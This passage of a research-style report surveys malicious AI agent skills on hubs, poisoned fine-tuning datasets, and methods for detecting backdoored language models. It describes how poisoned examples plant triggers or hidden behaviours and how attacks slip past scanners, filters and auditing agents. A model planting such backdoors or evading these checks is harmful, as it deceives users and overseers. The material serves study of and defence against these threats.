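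In the test, 95.7% of the same scanner's alarms were right, because 60% of the test skills were malicious. About one skill in eight was malicious on ClawHub at the time of Koi's first audit, and at that proportion two thirds of the alarms would have been right.

All of this assumes that the error rates from the test carry over to ordinary skills, and they may not. On SkillSafetyBench, a dataset not used in the main test, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills and flagged about 2 of 112 benign ones. At those rates, a scan of the 98,380 skills would raise only about 1,500 false alarms but catch just 46 of the 157 malicious skills. About 3% of the alarms would be correct, so the conclusion hardly changes.

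A scanner like this is still useful for deciding which skills people should review first. Under the original assumptions, reviewers would check about 6,300 skills instead of 98,380 and still see nearly all the malicious ones. Automatically blocking every flagged skill would be much harder to justify, because it would remove more than 40 harmless skills for each malicious one.

A more selective scanner can raise fewer false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 public skills that flagged 620, and two researchers confirmed 400 of those, nearly two thirds, as malicious. The other 220 were false alarms. They made up about 0.15% of the skills scanned, a rate roughly forty times lower than skill-vetter's in the test. The scan found malicious skills on all seven hubs it covered, including hubs that already ran scanners, but how many it missed is unknown.

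### Skills that pass and then spread

As with the Mir2k chat templates, a good scan result may not last. In July 2026, attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that stole users' credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. As with models, download counts don't measure the number of victims, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate them. But users who had approved one of these skills while it was harmless might not have had to approve the new version.

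Attackers can also get a malicious skill past a scanner. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR tested this with a harmless fake skill, which passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners and, by the firm's own count, reached 26,000 agents.

In November, AIR reported that an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular coding skills since July. The copies installed a program that gave the attacker access to Windows computers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the attacker's original account was gone by 26 November, but 487 public repositories still carried the malicious files. Most were copies that GitHub users had made of other repositories, and 20 belonged to real developers whose access the attacker had stolen. One of the malicious skills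 was still listed on the hub skills.sh, where its page showed that it had passed three separate security audits.

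## Screening a dataset before training

Anyone tuning a model on a stranger's dataset can first check who published it and whether they have the right copy. If they tune through a hosted service, the service runs its own checks on the file or on the resulting model. They can also run filters over the examples, and most of the research is about these filters.

### Origin and version records

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises people to load models from users and organisations they trust and rely on signed commits. A commit is a saved change to a repository, and its signature shows that the person who made the change held a particular secret key. The advice is about models that carry code but applies equally well to datasets. An intruder who took over a popular author's account could replace the examples but could not sign the change with the author's key. As with chat templates, users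 should keep to the exact version they checked.

Neither record shows what a model would learn from the examples. An honest author can unknowingly sign and publish poisoned data, for instance by recording a teacher agent that obeyed hidden instructions. Records for individual examples would help more. An owner who knows who contributed each example can limit how many come from one stranger and remove all of that person's examples if some turn out to be bad. Knowing which model wrote the responses is also useful, because subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model.

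A dataset's origin needs checking even when training on it gives good results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poisoned datasets that plant a backdoor in a model and also raise its score on a public test, which gives developers a reason to use them. When the attacker controlled only the training data, scores on a test the attacker had not altered rose by 2 to 37 points, and the backdoor worked at least 91% of the time. The experiments covered two small models and three tasks, with one run of each.

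Hugging Face scans files for malware at each commit, but the scan does not look for poisoned examples. If it finds an unsafe file, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

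### Checks by fine-tuning services

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a check that takes place after training. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, propaganda and advice on committing crimes. It blocks the model from use if the model fails more tests in any category than that category's threshold allows.

OpenAI also rejects some files before training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, one user complains that the company rejected a harmless file as unsafe without explaining why. Another complains that the service blocked the same dataset a month later.

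Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails. After training, it simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and checks for the same four kinds of content. Customers can't change the thresholds. The guidance names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the rules for newer models may differ.

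These checks should stop a dataset full of violent threats. But an advert at the end of a review summary doesn't fall into any of the categories, and testing the tuned model won't reveal a backdoor unless the test happens to include the trigger. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tuned GPT models through OpenAI's service using eight kinds of malicious dataset, and all eight got past the existing defences.

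Fewer people will go through upload checks in future, at least at OpenAI, which closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Microsoft planned to keep training open for GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026. People who tune an open-weight model on their own computers have no upload check, so any screening is up to them.

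### Filters on the examples

A filter scores each example and removes those that look most suspicious. The filters below measure different things, so they are likely to detect different kinds of poisoned examples.

| Filter | What it measures | Poison most likely to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unpredictable a language model finds the text | Strange words or garbled sentences |
| Training loss | How badly a partly tuned model predicts the response | Wrong labels |
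| Embedding clusters | How close the text is to others in meaning | A group of unusual texts that resemble each other |
| Language model as judge | Whether a model finds fault with the example | Openly false or harmful responses |
| Influence | How much the example would promote a chosen behaviour | Anything that teaches a behaviour the user has thought of |
| Trait projection | How strongly the example evokes a trait, such as malice, inside the model | Responses with an obviously bad character |

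#### Perplexity

Perplexity comes from the same quantity *L* that training lowers. For a text of *n* pieces, it is

perplexity = e^(*L*/*n*)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. A trigger made of random letters is hard to predict, so it raises the perplexity of the text around it.

Some filters remove each word in turn to see whether the rest of the text becomes more predictable. Like the word check tested on custom assistants, these filters tend to miss triggers that consist of a whole sentence or a grammatical form, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025). *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found that one such filter also failed when the trigger was the emotional style of a text.

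Recent poisoned data often has lower perplexity than the clean data. In the distillation experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 7.8 for the biased responses and 14.1 for the harmless ones. This is probably because a language model wrote the biased responses, and model-written text tends to be easy for another model to predict.

*BenchDoor* had similar results. Its filter, set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. In tests on written-out reasoning, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that a threshold low enough to catch 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than removing examples at random.

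A filter that removed the most predictable texts would have caught more of the poison in *BenchDoor*. But a user who doesn't know what attack to expect can't know whether to remove the most or the least predictable texts. Many harmless datasets also consist largely of model-written responses, which this filter would discard.

#### Training loss

A filter based on training loss scores only the response. The user tunes a model on the dataset for a short time, then removes the examples whose responses the model still predicts badly. If most hostile reviews have the label "negative", a hostile review labelled "positive" should have a high loss.

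In 2023, Wan and colleagues tested filtering by loss against their James Bond attack, which used 100 wrongly labelled examples. After two passes through the data, they could remove half of the poison by discarding the roughly 320 examples (6.3%) with the highest loss. A model retrained on the remaining data still made the attacker's intended error 35.2% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

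The screening's effectiveness depended heavily on timing. Removing half of the poisoned examples before any tuning would have meant discarding 22.4% of the data, because the model also predicted many good responses badly. After six passes, it would have meant discarding 53.2%, about as much as with random removal, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) retested the filter on an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Discarding half of a dataset of 10,000 examples removed only 48% of the poison. This test used six passes, by which point the filter had already failed for Wan and colleagues, so it doesn't show what an earlier check would have found.

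*BenchDoor* tested the loss filter after two passes, and the result was worse. The paper measures a filter by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen poisoned example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, but the loss filter scored 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other two, because nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one.

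The likely reason is that the poisoned examples in each dataset all called for the same kind of response, such as a refusal, which the model learned very quickly. Wrong labels stand out only while they contradict what the model has learned, and a model soon learns poison that follows a simple pattern.

#### Clusters, anomaly detectors and judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. If an attacker adds fifty nearly identical examples to a dataset, their embeddings may form a small cluster away from the others. Fifty harmless recipes in a dataset that is mostly about law might also form a separate cluster, so an unusual cluster is only a reason to look more closely.

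Poisoned examples may also not form a separate cluster. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tested CUBE, a method that searches for separate clusters among examples with the same label. CUBE ranked poisoned examples no better than chance. Rewriting a news story in an emotional style hardly changed its subject, so its embedding stayed close to those of the clean stories.

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested several other methods on their own attack, which makes a model reveal questions from its training data. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. Three of the methods were text anomaly detectors, programs that learn what most of a dataset looks like and flag whatever fits least well. They ran each detector on the instructions, the responses, and both together, and set it to flag the most unusual 2% of distinct texts.

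Five of these nine configurations found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would catch about two of the 100 poisoned ones, and would miss all of them roughly one time in seven, so most of the detectors were no better than chance. The exception was the CVDD detector run on responses alone, which caught 38.8% of the poison, or about 38 of 98 distinct poisoned responses. Of the responses it flagged, 36.9% were poisoned and the other 65 were false alarms.

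CVDD may have done better on responses because the poisoned responses were mathematics questions, while most of the others were worked answers. Another detector, DATE, caught 40.0% of the poisoned instructions, but this figure is misleading because there were few to find. The attacker had reused a few instructions many times, and the team removed duplicates before the test. The reported rates are consistent with DATE catching two of five distinct poisoned instructions, and only 2% of the instructions it flagged were poisoned.

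The team also used a language model to check whether each example suited the task, answered the request, and respected safety and privacy. It flagged roughly 235 examples, including about four (4.1%) of the poisoned ones. Choosing 235 examples at random would have caught about as many poisoned ones.

The judge's failure is not very surprising, because each poisoned example was a polite request for a mathematics question, answered with a sensible one. A judge has a better chance when the response itself is wrong or harmful. But even a judge that looks specifically for safety problems can fail. Balcells Obeso and colleagues produced data that passed safety screening and still made a model misaligned. *Thought-Transfer* also found that a language model could not separate poisoned from clean reasoning.

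#### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose that somebody built a much better filter for the same mixture, one that caught 90% of the poison and wrongly flagged only 5% of the benign examples. It would have this effect:

| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Benign | 5,040 | 252 | 4,788 |

Poisoned examples are rare, as malicious skills are, so only about a quarter of the removed examples would be poisoned. Losing 252 good examples out of 5,040 is probably acceptable. The ten poisoned examples that remain are a bigger concern, because ten were enough for many of the attacks in *PoisonForge*, though those attacks were different and the datasets had only 1,000 clean examples.

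The ten remaining poisoned examples would make up 0.2% of the filtered dataset, but for backdoors with an unusual trigger, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. The filter would have to catch more than 99% of them to leave fewer than one on average. Filtering could still be worthwhile against attacks that need hundreds of examples, such as the credential-stealing agent in *SilentCall*.

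The best detector in the real test would have left about 60 of the 98 distinct poisoned responses in the dataset. Since 50 poisoned examples were usually enough to increase leakage, removing the responses it found might not have prevented the attack.

#### Influence on a chosen behaviour

Most of these filters look for something unusual. Influence methods instead estimate what each example would do to the model. The user chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it, φ, such as how probable the model finds a set of malicious responses. The influence of a training example *z* is then

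influence(*z*) = −*g*(φ) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)

Here *g*(φ) and *g*(*z*) are the gradients of the behaviour measure and of the example's loss. The matrix *H* describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the model's weights change, so the formula accounts for the rest of the dataset as well as the example. A positive result means giving the example more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour. Calculating *H* exactly is impractical for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

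Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested screening on four datasets in which half of the examples contained dangerous medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed those ranked worst and retrained the model, which generally made it less malicious. Training on only the worst-ranked 10% to 20% could make it more malicious than training on everything. With insecure code, the model scored about 1 out of 100 for malice after training on the full dataset, and about ten times as high after training on a small selection.

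Wording can skew the scores that ordinary influence functions give training examples. For a malicious answer about revenge that also mentioned privacy and speech laws, the functions gave high scores to examples about legal terms and tax relief. The researchers' method measures influence on the model's internal concept of malice instead of on particular responses. It ranked examples about violence, crime and conspiracy theories higher, and was better at finding the examples to remove.

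These tests were easier than a real search for poisoned data, because the team knew what behaviour to look for and half of each dataset was bad. Both influence methods also used responses from a model already tuned on the suspect data, so a user would need to do a trial training run on the data before screening it.

Screening results may not carry over from one model to another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment, but those examples differed between models, so a hub couldn't publish one list of dangerous examples for all models. The researchers could not determine what made some examples worse than others. More influential examples tended to be more wrong and more assertive, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence.

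In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues found poisoned training examples without knowing in advance what behaviour they caused. They planted a backdoor in a model with 33 million weights and looked for internal features that had appeared because of the poisoned training. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features, and the poisoned ones were near the top. However, the method needs clean data for comparison, and half of the examples in this test were poisoned.

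#### Trait directions

A cheaper filter uses the model's activations. The user first finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. For each trait, the researchers combined a set of instructions that called for it with 30 questions and recorded 150 sets of activations. They recorded another 150 with instructions that called for the opposite. If *h₊* and *h₋* are the two averages, the trait direction is

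*v* = (*h₊* − *h₋*) / |*h₊* − *h₋*|

To score a training example, the base model reads the instruction *x* with its response *y*, and the user measures how far the activations *a*(*x*, *y*) point along *v*. Kowal and colleagues tested two versions:

simple projection = *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*)

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*)]

In the second version, *y′* is the base model's own response. The subtraction is useful because training on an example changes a model little if the model would already have given a similar response.

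Both versions are faster than ordinary influence functions, and neither needs a trial training run. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with simple projection, 142 seconds with the difference and about 1,160 seconds with ordinary influence functions. At these rates, scoring a dataset of 52,000 examples would take about 50 minutes, two hours and 17 hours respectively.

Both projections worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour the team was looking for. They found medical advice and opinions that would make a model malicious about as well as influence functions, or better. But they were much less reliable on mathematics mistakes, where simple projection sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum probably doesn't evoke malice when the model reads it, even though training on many wrong sums can make the model malicious.

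Kowal and colleagues also tried the filters on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Tuning on all of it raised a base model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Tuning on only the safest 5% according to simple projection gave the same score for following instructions, with a malice score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in malice may have come from training on less data, since malice generally rose with the amount of data.

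Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied projection to whole datasets, with less success. For each false fact, they compared the dataset that usually caused more misalignment with the one that caused less. They used eight traits and averaged over 70 question-answer pairs. Three traits, including overconfidence, showed almost no difference. For malice and callousness, the less harmful dataset scored higher on three of the facts. Only sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, was fairly consistent, and the team could not tell whether it was related to the misalignment.

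The method also measures only the traits somebody has chosen beforehand. A dataset that teaches a model to recommend one shop might not score highly for malice, callousness or sycophancy.

### Judging the dataset as a whole

A filter that scores one example at a time can catch a misspelled trigger, a wrong label or an openly dangerous response. It is unlikely to catch a kettle maker that biases the data toward its own brand if each favourable summary accurately reflects a favourable review, because every example is then correct. Someone would have to compare the brand's reviews to notice that all of them are favourable.

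A user could look for such patterns by counting. Suppose that 60% of all the summaries are favourable, but all 50 that mention one brand are. If the brand made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.6⁵⁰, or about one in 100 billion. This would stand out even if the user checked every phrase in the dataset. With ten reviews, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Among 100,000 phrases that each appear in ten reviews, about 600 would look this one-sided by accident. (These figures are invented for illustration and treat the reviews as independent.)

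Counting can reveal a large group of poisoned examples but would be less likely to reveal ten. It can also reveal poisoned examples that have no trigger. Sun and colleagues describe their poisoned examples as indistinguishable from benign ones. This is fair for a single poem that mentions Guatemala, but ten such poems are more noticeable to someone who compares them. In Furukawa and Oprea's dataset, the reused instructions might have revealed the attack.

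Screening should cover the final data mixture as well as the downloaded dataset, because adding clean examples can bring out a backdoor, as in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment.

Egler and colleagues screened datasets with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a dataset with software tools and then rates the risk from 0 to 10. The agent can open individual examples, ask other models to summarise the whole dataset in sections, and question both the tuned model and the original. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and ran 20 audits for each of eight malicious datasets and five benign ones. The table gives the share of malicious audits in which the agent flagged the dataset, at three false positive rates.

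| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| A standard safety test of the tuned model only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Examples, both models, and a safety test it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus dataset summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Only the first row describes screening before training. A user who relied on it would miss more than three quarters of the malicious datasets at a false positive rate of 1%. The methods in the other rows require a tuned model, but the training examples still help by showing the agent what to test. In one audit, the agent learned a secret code from three training examples and used it to question the model.

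The 56.2% detection rate in the last row depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 benign audits, a rate of 1%. If no false alarms are allowed, detection falls to 6.2%. Stronger agents are now available and might do better.

When it had only the examples to go on, the agent had particular trouble with encoded text, number lists written by a misaligned teacher, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. An agent that opens examples from that dataset at random would have to read 69 of them for an even chance of seeing a harmful one. Summarising every section solves this problem, provided that the model writing the summary recognises the harmful example and mentions it. Summaries are unlikely to help with the number lists, because the text contains nothing a reader could recognise as harmful.

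## Testing a tuned model for hidden behaviour

People who publish a tuned model often don't publish its training data, so a user can't screen the data and has to test the model itself. Ordinary questions are unlikely to reveal planted behaviour, since the tester doesn't know which trigger or task sets it off.

Most methods for detecting hidden behaviour look for a difference. A tester who also has the base model can check what the tuning changed. A tester who has only the suspect model can add phrases to its input and see whether any of them changes its behaviour.

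### Comparing responses with the base model

*Localize-and-Detect*, published in October 2026, looks for poison that makes certain words appear in responses to one task, as in *PoisonForge*. All three of its authors also worked on *PoisonForge*. The tester doesn't know the task or the words. They need responses from both models and each model's probabilities for the next piece of text, but not the weights.

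The first step narrows down the task. The tester has a list of 141 writing tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model continues every prompt by up to 64 pieces of text, and both models then read the same continuation. At each position, the tester compares the base model's probabilities for the next piece, *p*, with the tuned model's, *q*, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

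JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and KL(*p* ‖ *m*) is the sum of *p*(*w*) × log[*p*(*w*)/*m*(*w*)] over every possible next piece *w*. The divergence is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities, and about 0.69 if they have no likely word in common. In an invented example, the base model gives "moon" a probability of 90% and "sea" 10%, the tuned model gives each 50%, and the divergence is about 0.10. A task's score is the average divergence over its positions and prompts, and the three tasks with the highest scores go on to the second step.

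In the second step, the tester collects 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks and searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the tuned model's responses. A string counts only if it contains a meaningful word that is in neither the prompt nor any of the base model's responses. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's responses, the method reports the model as poisoned and names the task. For example, one model tuned on poems about Guatemala used the word "Guatemala" in 87% of its poems.

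The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. The team counted an attack as successful if its attack success rate was at least 60%, and 53 of the 108 attacks met that threshold.

| Stage | All 108 poisoned models | The 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Right task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
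| Planted text found when the tester is told the task | 64 | 49 |
| Both steps together | 56 | 45 |

Most of the missed models were ones in which the poison had not worked very well. Many of them were poisoned on the long-story task, where only 3 of the 36 attacks succeeded. A tester might still care about a model that inserts an advert into a third of its responses, and the 60% threshold will usually miss such a model. A lower threshold could help, since no clean model scored above 48.9% in 430 checks of individual tasks, while 77 of the poisoned models did when the team tested them on the right task.

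Both steps are necessary. Without the comparison with the base model's responses, the second step detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raised an alarm in 96 of the 430 clean checks. When the team skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. With so many tasks to search, some harmless phrase usually appears often enough to raise an alarm.

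The complete method flagged 1 of the 30 clean models. That model had learned from benign training data to write "make sure" in most of its conversation summaries. Among another 48 clean models, each tuned on a different task, the method flagged one or two per run, mostly because of the word "record". The method reports the words it found as well as a verdict, which helps because a person who saw these words could probably dismiss them quickly.

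The method can miss poisoning when the base model already uses the planted word. It missed two of three successful attacks that planted "birds" in poems, because the base model also wrote about birds.

The method also worked reasonably well in other settings. It named the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models and flagged one of nine clean ones. It also named the right task for 37 of 38 successful attacks on fully fine-tuned Llama models. But rewording the prompts cut the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves worked less often on the new wording. An attacker who knows how the method works can sometimes evade it.

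### Why broader training hides the poisoned task

The first step measures how much tuning changed the model on each task, but not whether poison caused the change. This mattered little in the main test because the clean examples covered only 20 tasks, which left few others that could rank in the top three. Even so, the poisoned task ranked first in only 12 of the 108 models. In the rest, one of the same two tasks ranked above it, and those two also ranked high in clean models.

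The team then retrained 12 of the models with the same 30 poisoned examples but with clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks. The complete method now identified the right task for at most 2 of the 12, compared with 8 before. An added sentence-generation task ranked first in every model, and the poisoned task usually fell out of the top three. Most of the attacks still succeeded, and the second step detected all of the successful ones when the tester specified the poisoned task.

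Passing ten tasks to the second step instead of three restored the number of correct reports to 8, but required 3.3 times as much response generation. It raised no false alarms in this test, but in the main test, passing ten tasks led to three of eight clean models being flagged.

The poisoned task was easier to find when the team replaced the 20 clean tasks with 1,000 general chat examples. It was among the top three in all 12 models. None of this clean data came from the 141 candidate tasks, so only the poisoned task stood out. The method thus does worst when the clean training data overlaps most with the tester's candidate tasks, and a tester who can't see the training data doesn't know how much it overlaps.

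The method also works poorly when the poisoned task isn't on its list. When the team removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A list of 141 tasks is long enough for a benchmark, but an attacker could choose a task that isn't on it.

### Looking for harm in the activations

A tester with the weights of both models can also compare their activations. *CANARY* (Parekh, June 2026) describes a way to detect harmful training examples even when the tuned model's responses look normal. The tester gives both models 10 to 30 prompts from the relevant field and records their activations at a middle layer as they finish processing each prompt, so neither model has to generate a response.

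The difference between the two sets of activations contains changes in style as well as changes in substance. To separate them, Parekh uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of a large number. The tester trains it on the base model, passes the difference through it, and sets the features that seem to reflect style and formatting to zero. The score for a prompt *x* is the squared length of what remains:

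S(*x*) = |D(mask(E(*h*_tuned(*x*) − *h*_base(*x*))))|²

where *h* stands for the activations, E turns them into features, and D turns the remaining features back into activations. The tester compares the average score with that of a model tuned on clean data.

In the main experiment, Parekh tuned a Qwen model with 500 million weights on medical advice, of which between 1% and 20% was harmful. Contaminated models scored higher than clean ones almost every time, even at 1% contamination. A threshold set two standard deviations above the clean average caught all the 1% contamination cases, and should also flag about 2.5% of clean scores. Tuning on harmless legal writing or random text did not raise the score.

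The method did less well on some other models. With SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, a contaminated score exceeded a clean one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was between 82% and 86% when the team's original Qwen model was tuned with a small adapter, which matters because many shared models are adapters.

Parekh also gives a formula for the smallest contamination the method could detect, and puts it at about 0.3% for the Qwen model. The formula assumes that the score rises in proportion to the contamination, but the measured gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination and only 3.7 at 20%. Because the measurements don't fit the assumption very well, the 0.3% limit is best read as a guess.

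The larger practical problem is getting a clean model for comparison. A user who doesn't know what data the model's author used would have to tune one on similar data. The user also has to choose prompts from the field where the harm lies, and the experiments covered only medical advice.

### Why one study sees poison at 1% and another doesn't

Parekh reports that harmful advice did not appear in the model's responses until it made up 7.5% of the training data. In *PoisonForge*, poisoning about 1% of the training data was enough to change the poems that many models wrote. *Localize-and-Detect* included 36 models with the same share of poisoned data, and its second step detected planted text in the responses of 15 of them when the tester knew the task.

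The two results at 1% poisoned data are compatible because only Parekh included clean examples of the same task. *PoisonForge* had no clean poems to offset the poisoned ones, whereas Parekh mixed harmful medical advice with sound medical advice, so at 1% the model saw about 99 good answers to medical questions for every bad one.

The behaviours also differ in how much of a response they affect and how easily a tester can spot them. A model can insert "Guatemala" into an otherwise normal poem, and a simple search will find the word. Harmful advice changes the substance of the answer, and somebody has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

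The 7.5% figure also depends on Parekh's test method, so lower levels of contamination are not generally undetectable. Parekh used 30 prompts and a method that exaggerates whatever the tuning changed, and counted harm as detectable if it appeared in more than 5% of responses. At 7.5% contamination, 4 of the 30 responses were harmful. A model that gave harmful advice 3% of the time would give none in about 40% of 30-response tests. In a later experiment in the same paper, a model with 5% contamination had a harm rate of 70%, presumably because the experiment used different prompts or a different way of generating text.

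A model's output probabilities can also reveal a behaviour before it appears in the model's text. In one of Parekh's side experiments, a simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as the activations did.

### Reading the difference between two models

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared several ways of turning the difference between two models into a list of words a person can read. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights. Two made the model bring up whales, one in response to a trigger phrase and the other whenever a prompt was about classical music. The other three made it repeat a fixed sentence, comply with harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk.

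Their best method compares weights. It takes the matrices through which each layer writes its results, subtracts the base model's version from the tuned model's, and breaks the difference into its strongest parts:

Δ*W* = *W*_tuned − *W*_base = *σ₁u₁v₁*ᵀ + *σ₂u₂v₂*ᵀ + …

In each part, *v* is a pattern of activity inside the layer, *u* is the direction in which the layer now pushes the model's activations when that pattern occurs, and *σ* is the strength of the push. The method then estimates which words the push would make more likely after passing through the remaining layers. For the whale backdoor with a trigger phrase, "whale" was first on the list, followed by common words such as "the" and "for". The method did not need the trigger or any training data.

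Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it in 12 settings, including versions of the backdoors that they had designed to be harder to find. In 11 settings, a word that gave away the behaviour was among the first ten listed. The team knew which words to look for, so this is not quite a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice that "whale" doesn't belong in the list, which is probably easy, or that "poor" and "failed" don't, which is probably harder.

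A simpler method compares the two models' output probabilities on 1,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the backdoor. It also ranked "whale" first, although the backdoored model never mentioned whales when the trigger was absent. On the ordinary versions of the backdoors, this method worked as well as any other. However, attackers who prepare for a particular method can often evade it, and none of the methods withstood everything the team tried.

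The team also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. These controls exposed some false alarms. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the word lists contained terms such as "illegal" and "harmful", which suggested that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. But when the team tuned adapters, such words ranked just as high in the control's lists, because the control had also been trained on refusals. Another method, which looks for the trigger in the weights applied to a layer's input, ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors but did the same for the control. A high rank showed that the phrase had been important in training, but the tester would still have to check whether it activated a backdoor.

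*Localize-and-Detect* ran into the same difficulty. When it compared the models' activations instead of their probabilities, the right task was among the top three for only 25 to 29 of the 108 poisoned models, against 73 with probabilities. Adding clean tuned models as a further reference raised this to all 108. But in three pairs of poisoned and clean models trained on the same task, one of these improved signals ranked that task first for both models, so it was detecting what a model had trained on, whether or not the model was poisoned.

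### Searching a single model for its trigger

Sometimes a tuned model's author doesn't name the base model, or the tester doesn't trust it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

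The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message in the chat template, and lets the model continue. The model often responds with something resembling an example from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
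3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's responses substantially.

The third step gives each candidate *x* a score, averaged over the prompts *p*:

score(*x*) = average of [γ A(*x*, *p*) + δ H(*x*, *p*) + ζ D(*x*, *p*)]

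Candidates with lower scores look more like triggers. A measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low in backdoored models because they process the trigger almost separately. H measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and it falls sharply if the trigger leads to a fixed response. D measures how probable the model's normal response remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

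The team tested 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence and six with one that produces insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but the team ran this check only for fixed responses, and 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

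In two of the five misses on fixed responses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three it was, but a fragment of the planted response scored better. This makes sense, because the model had memorised the response in the poisoned examples as thoroughly as the trigger.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half of the time. The scanner caught one of the insecure-code models with a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model's code much less secure. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses. However, the Phi models in Microsoft's test were less responsive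 to inexact triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-response models. On Llama models, their scanner detected 83% of the backdoors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted response, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which must be given the response in advance, detected 42%.

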